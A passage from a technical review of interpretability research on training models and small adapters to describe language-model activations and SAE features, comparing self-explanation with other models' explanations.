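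Training a LoRA adapter works as well as training all the weights, so learning to label features apparently doesn't require large changes to the model. With Gemma-2-9B as both target and explainer, the judge score was 43.5, compared with about 33 for the lookup and 24 for SelfIE. The methods rank in the same order, but the scores are much lower, so a score like 76 applies to one model with one set of labels.

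The explainer hardly uses the layer number in its prompt. When Li and colleagues left the number out or gave a wrong one, about three quarters of the first ten tokens of its descriptions stayed the same. Features from different layers seem to share roughly the same space, at least for this purpose.

#### Where the vector goes in

Meng and colleagues insert the direction at the layer from which the SAE took it and train only the layers above. The lower layers stay frozen, which keeps the space at that layer as it was when the SAE learned its directions. They add the vector to the existing activations and tie its length to theirs:

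$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar n\, \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average length of the activations at the positions where the vector goes in, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.2.

After Gemma 3 27B was trained this way on 48,000 filtered labels, its descriptions agreed with the reference for 52.3% of held-out features, compared with 1.6% before training. Training on 1,500 labels was enough to reach 36.4%. The strength made little difference for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1, where agreement stayed between 50.6% and 53.6%, and agreement fell to 18.9% only at 0.01. But Meng and colleagues always used the same strength in training and testing. Their result shows that a model can learn to read vectors at almost any reasonable scale, but a trained explainer might still do worse at a scale it hasn't seen.

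The skill carries over to a different SAE for the same layer, with about 65,000 features instead of 262,000. Agreement there was 64.4%, although the test features differ and may be easier. The explainer can also describe combinations of features. When Meng and colleagues inserted a feature for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, it answered "love of coffee", which a lookup of single labels would not return. They chose this example from several and did not measure how often the explainer describes combinations correctly.

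Researchers have not settled where the vector should go. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) train explainers to answer broader questions about activations. On Qwen3-8B, every run that replaced the token's embedding with the vector did much worse than runs that added the vector after the second layer, though they did not test this formally. They note that the residual stream changes direction sharply at the start and slowly afterwards, so a vector from a later layer may not suit the embedding layer. Li and colleagues, however, replace the embedding and still get good results.

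### A small adapter in front of a frozen model

Pepper and colleagues also replace the embedding, but they learn only how to transform the vector. Their simplest useful adapter is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $\alpha$ is one number and $b$, the bias, is a vector as wide as the model's activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, with $d = 4096$ dimensions, this makes $d + 1 = 4097$ trainable numbers.

To train the adapter, they scale the vector $h$ to length 1, apply the adapter, and put the result in place of a placeholder token in a prompt that asks for the token's meaning. The model's reply already begins with "The meaning of", the placeholder and an opening quotation mark. They then compute the cross-entropy loss on the label, as in fine-tuning, and adjust $\alpha$ and $b$ to reduce it. The error signal passes back through the whole language model, but the model's weights do not change. Each label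 ends in a closing quotation mark, so the adapter also has to learn to make the model stop after one description.

Pepper and colleagues compared this with both simpler and more flexible adapters. The table gives the loss on held-out examples for SAE features from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and for the Wikipedia topic vectors.

| Adapter | Trainable numbers | Loss, SAE features | Loss, topic vectors |
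|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ (no change) | 0 | 4.834 | 3.858 |
| $\alpha h$ | 1 | 4.543 | 3.523 |
| $\alpha h + b$ | 4,097 | 1.787 | 1.366 |
| $UV^\top h + b$, rank 4 | 37,000 | 2.002 | 1.811 |
| $\alpha h + UV^\top h + b$, rank 4 | 37,000 | 1.694 | 1.293 |
| $\alpha h + UV^\top h + b$, rank 64 | 528,000 | 1.619 | 1.205 |
| $Wh + b$ (full matrix) | 16.8 million | 1.743 | 1.160 |

The term $UV^\top h$ multiplies $h$ by a low-rank matrix, the product of two thin matrices. At rank 4, this term responds to only four directions in the input. Leaving out $\alpha h$ therefore loses nearly everything else about $h$, which is why it hurts so much at this rank.

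#### What the bias does

Adding $b$ to $\alpha h$ reduces the loss on SAE features by 2.76, about 85% of the best adapter's total reduction of 3.22. The untrained model assigns the tokens of the correct label a geometric mean probability of about 0.8%, and the adapter with 4,097 parameters raises this to about 17%.

But the bias $b$ is the same for every feature, so it can't contain information about a particular one. It can still lead the model to write the right kind of answer. Pepper and colleagues tested this by training an adapter on labels in capital letters. At a scale of 0.5, where the bias dominates, all of the descriptions were in capitals, and at 5.5 only 1.4% were. The descriptions were most accurate at 2.1, where text written from them activated the feature 42.8% of the time. The description of feature 41101 was "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING" at 2.1, but at 5.5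 it was about a preposition.

Much of the 85% therefore comes from better wording. The hit rate from generation scoring is a better measure of accuracy, and its gains are smaller but still substantial. With six attempts per feature, the adapter $\alpha h + b$ raised the hit rate from 30.1% to 46.1% on Llama Scope features, and from 36.4% to 59.2% on features from another SAE released by the interpretability company Goodfire.

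The bias can also mislead readers. Pepper and colleagues gave their adapters a vector of zeros, which leaves only $b$. An adapter trained on SAE labels produced a bland description about specific locations and their characteristics. One trained on Wikipedia topics produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin", and another, for Qwen-14B, described the 1976 Ebola outbreak in Zaire. An adapter can thus give a precise and confident description of an empty input, and a reader who sees only the description can't tell that the input was empty.

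#### When a full matrix helps

On SAE features, the full matrix overfits. Its loss falls to 0.64 on the training features but is 1.743 on new ones, worse than that of the rank-64 adapter, which has a thirtieth of the parameters. On topic vectors, however, the full matrix is the best adapter in the table. With six attempts, the right topic ranked first for 93.7% of held-out topics, compared with 79.4% for $\alpha h + b$ and 1.3% without training. The model also does more than repeat the prompt. Given a vector for a request about "propagating gradients back through a neural network", it mentioned backpropagation, a word absent from the request, in four of five sampled descriptions.

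Pepper and colleagues attribute the contrast to the number of directions in which the vectors vary. Over 90% of the variance of the topic vectors lies in about 200 dimensions, so only the matrix's effect on those dimensions matters much. This leaves $4096 \times 200$, or about 800,000, parameters that training can use effectively. SAE features spread over nearly all 4,096 dimensions, so a full matrix has enough usable parameters to act almost like a lookup table, storing a separate answer for each of some tens of thousands of features.

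The number of labels does not seem to explain why a full matrix overfits on SAE features but not on topics, even though each topic has about 17 labels and each SAE feature only one. Pepper and colleagues trained a full matrix on topics with a single label each, and the loss on new topics kept falling. They also gave each SAE feature six labels, and the matrix still began to overfit about a third of the way through the first pass over the data. The lookup-table explanation remains a conjecture, however.

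The flexible adapter, a full matrix, is also worse at other tasks. After training on topics, its hit rates on the two sets of SAE features were 22.1% and 32.0%, lower than with no training. The simple adapter trained on the same topics reached 39.3% and 47.0%.

Training only 4,097 numbers is not always enough. On topics in Qwen-2.5-7B, $\alpha h + b$ ranked the correct topic first only 8.3% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a rank-64 adapter and 52.6% for a full matrix. The gap was smaller in Gemma-2-9B, at 46.9% against 81.3%. Llama seems unusually easy to adapt in this way.

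But one adapter can work for every layer. A single $\alpha h + b$ adapter trained on SAE features from all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than 32 adapters each trained for its own layer. This fits what Li and colleagues found when they removed the layer number, though it may also mean that the bias is mainly a general instruction to describe things, which would be useful at any layer.

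### How an explainer can beat its own labels

Li and colleagues' explainer had a simulator score of 45.1, slightly higher than the 43.3 of the labels it was trained on. Pepper and colleagues found larger differences with generation scoring. The rows below show hit rates in percent on features held out from training. In each row, the adapter was trained on labels for the same SAE.

| Model and SAE | Trained adapter | Original label | Label plus five paraphrases | Untrained SelfIE |
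|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 46.1 | 36.6 | 41.1 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Goodfire | 59.2 | 50.8 | 56.1 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Goodfire | 69.7 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 48.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 38.9 | 32.6 | 39.1 | 28.5 |

An adapter's descriptions can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on, just as a straight line fitted to a thousand noisy measurements can be closer to the truth than most of them. Each feature label contains errors of its own, and an adapter with a few thousand parameters cannot memorise them one by one. It can only learn how directions in general relate to descriptions, and the rest comes from how the model itself uses the direction. Errors that occur in every label don't average out this way.

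For example, the adapter had not seen feature 41101 in training, and text written from the feature's label activated it only 2% of the time. At scale 1, the adapter described the feature as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", with a hit rate of 100%. At scales 2 and 3 it expressed the same meaning in different words, with hit rates of 98% and 100%. Over the same range, the untrained model's descriptions had changed from a hill to an alarm to a meeting.

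Pepper and colleagues admit that they picked this example for effect. Similar cases are rare. In the Goodfire SAE for the 8B model, 30 of 4,541 test features had a label that failed in every paraphrase and an adapter description that worked ten times out of ten. In Llama Scope, the same was true of 87 of 3,243 test features.

The headline comparison, 70% against 50%, flatters the adapter. It writes six different descriptions per feature, at six scales, and a first round of generation scoring selects one of them. An original label repeated six times gains nothing from that selection. Paraphrases at least offer some variety, and against them the lead at 70B is 9 points instead of 20, while on Gemma it disappears. (Paraphrases can't add information that the label lacks, so they are not a perfect comparison either.)

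Selection seems to have contributed substantially in the experiment with capital letters, where the adapter never exceeded 42.8% at any single scale but reached 60.7% when scoring was used to choose among descriptions from six scales. The original labels for the same SAE scored 50.8%, so someone who used the adapter at one fixed scale might get descriptions worse than the labels. To get better ones, they would need to generate several and test them with the SAE.

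The results from detection scoring are similar but weaker. For the 70B model, the simple adapter had an F1 of 0.760, against 0.701 for the paraphrases and 0.673 for the original labels. On Llama Scope features in the 8B model, the best adapter and the labels tied at 0.722.

#### Training on the test itself

If a test can choose the best description after training, it can also supply the training signal. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, first fine-tune an explainer on Neuronpedia labels and then improve it with the target's activations. For each new feature, the explainer writes several candidate descriptions. Another model writes short texts to fit each candidate, and the candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces:

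$$s(e) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}_e} a_t$$

where $\mathcal{T}_e$ is the set of texts written from description $e$ and $a_t$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. The best candidate is paired with one that is clearly worse but still fairly good, and the explainer learns to make the first more probable and the second less so. This method of training on pairs is called direct preference optimisation. He and colleagues run it twice, using the improved explainer to write the candidates for the second round.

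Imitating the labels was the weakest stage on all three main scores. For one feature in Llama-3.1-8B, the explainer first wrote "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the resulting texts activated the feature. After two rounds, it described the feature as shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and all the resulting texts activated it.

At the two tested layers of Llama-3.1-8B, 58.4% and 52.3% of the texts written from the final explainer's descriptions activated the feature, compared with 33.9% and 27.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels. But labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 55.7% and 49.7%. The default labels came from the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so switching to a better labeller would have achieved most of the improvement. An explainer's lead over its labels may therefore reflect the quality of the labels as much as that of the explainer.

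The reward also has the bias of generation scoring, which favours narrow descriptions. The explainer in He et al. described one feature as film titles that include the word "Hates". A text with three such titles activated the feature about four times as strongly as any example on record. This is good evidence that the feature responds to "Hates", but it doesn't show that the word has to be in a film title.

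### Larger models

The explainer and the target are the same model in these experiments, so a larger target also means a larger explainer. Pepper and colleagues wanted to know whether larger models get better at describing their own vectors or are just better at describing things in general. They trained full-matrix adapters on topic vectors from four Qwen-2.5 models, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, pooling vectors from the middle half of each model's layers.

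For comparison, Pepper and colleagues used a version of the party game Taboo. The model receives the name of a topic in plain text and has to describe it without using the name or an obvious synonym. They then use the same retrieval test to see whether it can identify the topic from the description. This measures how much the model knows about the topic and can put into words, which they treat as an upper limit on what the adapter could extract.

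The Taboo score levels off at an intermediate size, while the adapter's score keeps rising up to 72B, so the gap narrows. Without training, the correct topic is among the first hundred results less than 2% of the time at every size. Larger models seem to improve at this task more than you would expect from their general ability.

The ceiling is not strict, because the adapter is allowed to name the topic, unlike the Taboo player. A more serious problem is that larger models usually have wider activations, and a full-matrix adapter grows with the square of the width, so the 72B model also had a much larger adapter. Only the 14B and 32B models have the same width. The 32B model did better averaged over layers but worse at each model's best layer, where the right topic came first 32.3% of the time, against 39.9% for the 14B model. Pepper and colleagues note that the 32B model's best layer is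 unusually early, 38% of the way through the network, and suggest that its later layers may be used mainly to prepare the output. The upward trend is encouraging, but it rests on only four models, and the one comparison that holds adapter size fixed gives a mixed result.

### What speaks for each route

Pepper and colleagues also trained rank-4 LoRA adapters on their data, following the method of *Activation Oracles*. LoRA ranked the correct topic first 81.6% of the time, compared with 82.9% for their full matrix. On Goodfire features, LoRA had a hit rate of 62.3%, compared with 59.2% for $\alpha h + b$. The full matrix and $\alpha h + b$, which both leave the model frozen, are different adapters, each suited to its data. LoRA did about as well on both datasets without that choice. Performance gives little reason to prefer either approach.

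The main reason to freeze the model is that its explanations are easier to trust. Pepper and colleagues object that fine-tuning alters the model under study. Li and colleagues avoid this by freezing the target, but their explainer is then no longer the same model as the target, as it is with an adapter. If a model has some advantage in explaining itself, freezing it is the safest way to keep that advantage. An adapter with only a scale and a bias also leaves little room for shortcuts, because it treats every direction alike. Fine-tuning adds many parameters that could learn to produce plausible labels for the wrong reasons. This argument applies much less to the full-matrix adapter, which has 16.8 million parameters. Adapters also take little compute to train. Training took four to six hours on one A100 graphics processor for the 7B and 14B models, and nine to fifteen hours on three of them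 at 70B. An adapter trained on topics doesn't need an SAE.

Fine-tuning is more flexible. Li and colleagues also use it to train explainers for the patching task, while Pepper and colleagues' adapters only answer what a vector means. Pepper and colleagues suggest training on more questions but haven't tried it. A fine-tuned explainer can also give a usable answer at one scale, while the adapter's best results depend on generating six descriptions and choosing one. This is a small problem for someone improving the labels of a large SAE, because the SAE can test the candidates. It matters more for a whole activation from the middle of a conversation, where there is no single feature to test against and the reader has to decide which of the six fluent descriptions to believe.

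## Comparing a model's account of its own features with another model's

Most of the explainers so far started as copies of their targets, but the training doesn't require this. A researcher could also train Qwen on labels for Llama's features. If Llama describes those features better than Qwen does, it has privileged access in the sense defined earlier.

### The test for behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) developed a version of this test for predictions of behaviour in *Looking Inward*. They ask a model about a response it has not given. For example, they might show it the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and ask for the second character of the word it would write next. If that word is "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model has to answer without writing out any reasoning first. To find the right answer, the researchers give the model only the unfinished sentence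 in a separate conversation and see how it continues.

"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) fine-tuned pairs of models on 30,000 questions about the behavior of one model in the pair. On datasets not used in training, Llama-3.1-70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8% of the time. When the questions were about GPT-4o, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%.

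The test needs both directions because one model may simply be better at this kind of question. As a rough approximation, suppose that explainer $E$'s score on target $T$ is

$$s(E,T) = a_E + d_T + m\,[E = T]$$

where $a_E$ is the explainer's general skill, $d_T$ is how easy the target is to predict, and $m$ is a bonus that applies only when they are the same model. Model A's lead over B on target A is then $a_A - a_B + m$, and B's lead over A on target B is $a_B - a_A + m$. The average of the two leads is $m$. Llama and GPT-4o have leads of 16.7 and 12.8 points, so the bonus is about 15.

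More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Llama also got better at predicting how often it would give each response, even though its training answers gave only its most likely response to each prompt. On one task, training on its own behaviour reduced the average error in these predictions from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3.

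Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by simulating itself, working out internally what it would write and then identifying the second character. This would explain why the models failed at questions about longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a review is too long to compute in one go. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but point out that the model need not represent anything about its own states to simulate itself.

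### Why the comparison needs an outsider

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that the definition of introspection should include a comparison with outsiders. They are responding to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who count a model as introspecting if it describes an internal state correctly and that state helped to cause the description. Comşa and Shanahan's example is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A model would meet their definition if it wrote a sentence about elephants, noticed that the sentence was rather plain and concluded that its temperature must be low.

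Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He reads it and correctly reports that he has a fever. This also meets the definition, although anyone could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require the model's process to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Otherwise, they argue, asking the model is no better than asking an external evaluator.

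Four GPT and Gemini models wrote factual, ordinary or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from *World of Warcraft*), then judged whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none beat chance.

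Temperature is hard for a model to report because the software applies it to the output probabilities after the last layer, so the network never receives the setting as an input. At best, a model could detect that it had written a word to which it had assigned a low probability. Failure to report temperature is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can report states that the network does compute, such as the activation of a "city names" feature.

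The standard that Song and colleagues propose is also harder to meet than the one in *Looking Inward*, since a model has to beat every procedure that takes little compute, not just one chosen rival. For an open model such as Llama, one of those procedures is to download a copy and fine-tune it, which anyone can do. So a comparison between explainers can show whether Llama's weights are a better starting point for explaining Llama than another model's weights, but it can't show that Llama has access to something that outsiders lack in principle.

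### Five explainers for the same features

Li and colleagues ran this comparison on SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five models to describe these features: the target itself; its predecessor Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of the target trained further to follow instructions; the much larger Llama-3.1-70B; and Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of similar size. The measures are the same as before, and all scores are out of 100.

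| Explainer | Judge score, SAE features | Simulator score, SAE features | Simulator score, whole activations | Simulator score, activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
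| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |

Qwen's judge score is nearly as high as the target's. Part of that score probably reflects the style of the labels, which any competent model can imitate. Qwen scores less than half as high as Llama on whole activations, which none of the explainers were trained on. Its score there is also below the 43.3 that Llama reached with SelfIE, without any training. Qwen apparently learned to label SAE directions correctly without learning to read Llama's activations more generally.

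The result also holds with Gemma-2-9B as the target. Llama-3.1-8B got a judge score of 34.5 when describing Gemma's features, 9 points below Gemma's own score and barely above the nearest-neighbour lookup. However, these feature comparisons run in only one direction for each pair. Li and colleagues don't report how well Qwen describes its own features, or how well Gemma describes Llama's, so differences in general skill could account for some of the gaps. But the 70B model's low scores make it unlikely that skill is the main factor.

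### How many labels each explainer needs

A copy of the target model also learns from far fewer labels. Li and colleagues trained explainers on 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full training set, and compared each method's results with its own final score.

| Method | Judge score, SAE features | Simulator score, SAE features | Simulator score, whole activations | Simulator score, activation differences |
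|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 80% | 89% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 24% | 46% | 66% |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 55% | 56% | 55% | 75% |

Llama's final scores are also higher, so the absolute gaps are larger than these percentages suggest. With only a thousand labels per layer, Llama's judge score is about 54, the lookup's is about 32 and Qwen's is about 25. Training Qwen on so few labels would be worse than copying the label of the most similar feature, which requires no training.

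Part of the reason is geometric. Qwen's projection for each layer is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix that starts out random. The 1,024 training vectors span at most 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions, and training on them does not change what the matrix does to a vector at right angles to all of them. Qwen may therefore receive much of a new feature through a projection that is still random, while the copy of Llama receives the feature in the form its layers already use.

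Needing fewer labels may not save much money. Paulo and colleagues paid $200 per million features. At that rate, labels for the whole training set of about 4 million features would cost roughly $800, and Neuronpedia's labels are free to download. The saving would matter more for labels that people need to check carefully, or for a model that nobody has labelled yet.

### Compatible representations

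The table of five explainers weakens the case for calling this self-knowledge. Llama-3-8B, a different model from the target, scores within a point of it on all four measures. With Gemma, the instruction-tuned version described the base model's features better than the base model did, with a judge score of 57.1, which is 13.7 points higher. Li and colleagues think the gain from instruction tuning outweighs the small changes to Gemma's activations. That seems plausible, but the result still contradicts their hypothesis as worded, that a model trained to explain itself does so more accurately than other models trained to explain it.

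Researchers already treat closely related models as interchangeable. He et al. train instruction-tuned models to explain features of the corresponding base models, because the activations of the two models have the same number of dimensions.

A more economical explanation is that an explainer does well when its activations resemble the target's. Li and colleagues propose this themselves and measure the resemblance by running the same text through both models. For each SAE feature $v$ of the target, they check whether the direction is active on the same tokens in the explainer $\mathcal{E}$ as in the target $\mathcal{M}$:

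$$\text{similarity}(\mathcal{E},\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,v}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\mid v}\Big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\langle h^{\mathcal{E}}_{\ell,t}(x),v\rangle,\ \langle h^{\mathcal{M}}_{\ell,t}(x),v\rangle\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ ranges over the texts on which the feature is most active. The similarity to Llama-3.1-8B is 94% for Llama-3-8B, 89% for the instruction-tuned version, 54% for the 70B model with its pre-trained projection and 0.1% for Qwen. In other words, Llama's "city names" direction picks out cities in Llama-3-8B too, but in Qwen it picks out nothing in particular. The explainers' scores broadly follow this order.

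Qwen may have a city feature despite its near-zero similarity, because the feature could point in another direction. If someone rotated all the activations in a copy of Llama and adjusted the weights to compensate, the copy would write exactly the same text, but its similarity to the original would be about zero. It would presumably also explain the original's vectors poorly until someone gave it a way to undo the rotation. The difference in coordinates would be enough to cause this, even if the copy had lost no access to its own features.

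#### What a better projection can do

The 70B model provides a test of this explanation. In one run, its projection started out random, as Qwen's did. In the other, Li and colleagues first trained the projection on web text, without any feature labels, to turn the target's activations into the 70B model's activations for the same text:

$$\min_{\Pi_\ell}\ \big\|h^{\mathcal{E}}_{\ell,t} - \Pi_\ell\, h^{\mathcal{M}}_{\ell,t}\big\|_2$$

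This raised the judge score from 63.9 to 74.1, closing more than four fifths of the gap to the 8B model with the same kind of training (LoRA). On whole activations, the score rose from 12.6 to 33.8, closing slightly more than half of the gap.

The two runs also differ in other ways. LoRA training could make only low-rank changes to the projection, so the random matrix stayed mostly random. The pre-trained projection had already been trained on whole activations from the same collection of web text as the test. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much alignment alone contributes. Li and colleagues report no pre-trained projection for Qwen, which would have been more informative. Qwen's score of 21.1 on whole activations may be due more to a bad conversion than to an inability to describe Llama.

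*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (May 2026) suggests that a good conversion can remove most of the gap. It describes an adapter that turns one activation into a series of vectors, which another model, the explainer, reads in place of words. The researchers first train the adapter, with the explainer frozen, to make the explainer reproduce the text that led to the activation. They then train the adapter and a LoRA adapter in the explainer together on 950,000 questions and answers about such texts.

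For activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama as its own explainer scored 0.286 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Qwen3-4B scored 0.274, Qwen3-8B 0.283 and Qwen3-14B 0.296. On BERTScore, which compares meanings, Llama scored 0.379 and Qwen3-14B 0.388. So an unrelated model of the same size came close to Llama, and a larger one did slightly better. Models usually explained their own activations moderately better than Qwen3-4B did, but most of them were larger than Qwen3-4B, and the gap was smallest for the 4B version of Gemma 3.

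This task differs from labelling features because the questions are about the text that the target had read, and a larger model may be better at guessing the answer from partial information. The training also included whole activations, whereas Qwen in the experiment by Li and colleagues was trained only on SAE features. That difference could explain much of why the gap is small here and very large in their experiment.

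Song and colleagues found a parallel result for behaviour. In other experiments, which Lindsey summarises, models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, and being the very same model gave no benefit beyond that. In the formula for the two-way test, the all-or-nothing bonus $m$ would become a quantity that grows with similarity and is largest for the model itself. *Looking Inward* could not have detected this, because none of its pairs were nearly identical models.

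Singh and colleagues conclude that the advantage in describing activations simply follows from the architecture. A model already computes in its own space, and any other model has to be aligned with that space before it can read the vectors. Lindsey is more willing to call this privileged access, meaning access to the model's own set of learned abstractions, but agrees that the comparisons do not show that a model is aware of its own processing. They disagree mostly about whether the term "privileged access" fits. Both readings predict that Llama-3-8B will do about as well as Llama-3.1-8B, and it does.

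### Patching with and without the activation

Li and colleagues tested a pair of models in both directions for patching. They also trained explainers that received the prompt, the token and the layers but not the vector.

| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Has-changed F1 | Content match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, no vector | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
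| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, no vector | 45.2 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |

With the vector, each model predicts its own outcomes better than the other model does, so a difference in general skill can't explain the leads. In exact match, Qwen leads by 9.9 points and Llama by 6.9, an average of 8.4.

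But Qwen without the vector beats Llama with it, by 59.9 to 54.1, and Llama without the vector beats Qwen by 45.2 to 41.7. In the Paris and Rome example, an explainer without the vector has no information about what replaced the activation for "Paris", so its lead over the other model must come from something else.

The advantage most likely arises because a copy of the target tends to give the same answers as the target. When a swap has no effect, the correct prediction is the target's original answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose Qwen wrongly places some lesser-known city in Spain. A copy of Qwen will tend to make the same error and predict "Spain", while Llama may predict the correct country. Binder and colleagues found the same advantage in a different setting. It comes from being able to compute the target's output, and it would exist even if no activations were changed.

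The data also allow a rough limit on how much of the lead comes from reading the vector. One would want to know how much the vector helps a model explain itself, and subtract how much it helps the other model:

$$D = \big[s(\text{self}, v) - s(\text{self}, \varnothing)\big] - \big[s(\text{other}, v) - s(\text{other}, \varnothing)\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the explainer does not receive the vector. Li and colleagues do not report the last term, the other model's score without the vector. As long as receiving the vector does not make the other model worse, though, $D$ can be no larger than the first bracket. That is 4.1 points for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama, or 41% and 49% of their leads. More than half of the advantage in each case therefore exists without the activation.

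The pattern is less clear for the question of whether the answer changes at all, where Qwen with Llama's vector scores 75.1 and Llama without it scores 73.9. Both models can get much of this part right from the position of the swap alone.

Feature descriptions are different because the question contains no text that the explainer could continue in the target's place. An explainer that labels a "city names" direction has to get the topic from the vector, and the target's advantage is mostly that it can use the vector without converting it first. "Privileged access" therefore covers both an advantage in reading vectors and an advantage in predicting answers. The advantage in reading vectors matters most to someone who needs an explainer to notice an unusual activation in the middle of a conversation.

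### Further comparisons in 2026

In a November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues report that explainers usually work better when initialized from the target model than from another model. Recent studies have mostly not found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) both tested predictions of how changes to a prompt affect the answer, and neither found a consistent advantage for models predicting themselves.

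*The Quine Test* (2026) compares a model's descriptions of itself with an observer's descriptions of it. When both had the same information and prompt, it made no detectable difference who wrote the description. Other models that used the descriptions matched the described model's behaviour with an average fidelity of 0.798 in both cases.

A null result of this sort may only mean that there was little to know about that model in particular. If nearly all models react to a situation in the same way, an outsider can predict any of them by knowing what models usually do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much room is left for self-knowledge:

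$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between one model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.90 and $c$ is 0.95, only about 10% of the reliable variation is specific to the model, and even perfect self-knowledge could help explain no more than that. The estimate depends on which other models are in the pool.

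This may help explain why the advantage is so much easier to find for features. Most models will have some way of representing city names, but the direction Llama uses for them is particular to Llama and its close relatives. The questions in *Looking Inward* also leave plenty of room for such an advantage, since models differ a good deal in which word they would write next.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a behavioural study, does find an advantage for a model's own explanations. It tests whether a model's explanation of its answer helps to predict what the model will do on other questions. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently more helpful, even when the other model was stronger. Some models might have had this advantage because they had seen their own written reasoning,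 but it was also significant for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any. However, the replacements always came from a different model family, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage comes from self-knowledge or whether another model from the same family would have had it too.

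## Checking that a description comes from the activations

Suppose a target model reads text about a person called Alice, and an explainer model that receives the target's activations outputs the country Alice comes from. The target may have recalled the country, and the explainer may have decoded it from the activations. Alternatively, the explainer may have decoded only that the text mentions Alice and supplied the country from its own memory. The answer can be the same in both cases, but it is evidence about what the target recalled only in the first. Millicent Li and colleagues give this example and raise the objection behind it. They are a different group from Belinda Li's, which trained explainers for SAE features and patching.

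The group calls information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. Privileged access is a separate concept, which concerns whether a model explains itself better than other models do. Llama could be far better than Qwen at reading Llama's activations and still recover only the prompt from them.

### Answering from the prompt alone

Millicent Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes on the activation of a single token and the LatentQA decoder on the activations of every token at one layer. Earlier studies had evaluated both on short factual questions. For example, the target model receives the text "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and the explainer has to complete "The official currency of". Other questions are about the origins of dishes, athletes' sports and positions, the makers of products, and the constellations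 of stars.

As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the prompt and the question as ordinary text, with no activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the six kinds of question.

| Model (target and explainer) | Text only | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

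The Llama decoder scored higher than the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but lower on the origins of dishes (0.45 against 0.58).

Despite the tie for Llama, the decoder may be using what the target has computed. The target and decoder start from the same model and contain the same facts about currencies, so a decoder that reads "dollar" from the activations scores the same as one that recalls it from its own weights. The benchmark doesn't distinguish these cases, so a high score on it is no evidence that a decoder has learned anything about the target.

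Some people who build explainers have found hints of the same problem. Bauer and colleagues trained a model with the same objective as their activation oracles, but gave it the text that produced the activations instead of the activations themselves. It performed about as well as an oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. They also note that the text-only model is a copy of the target, so it computes much the same activations when it reads the text and may be able to use them.

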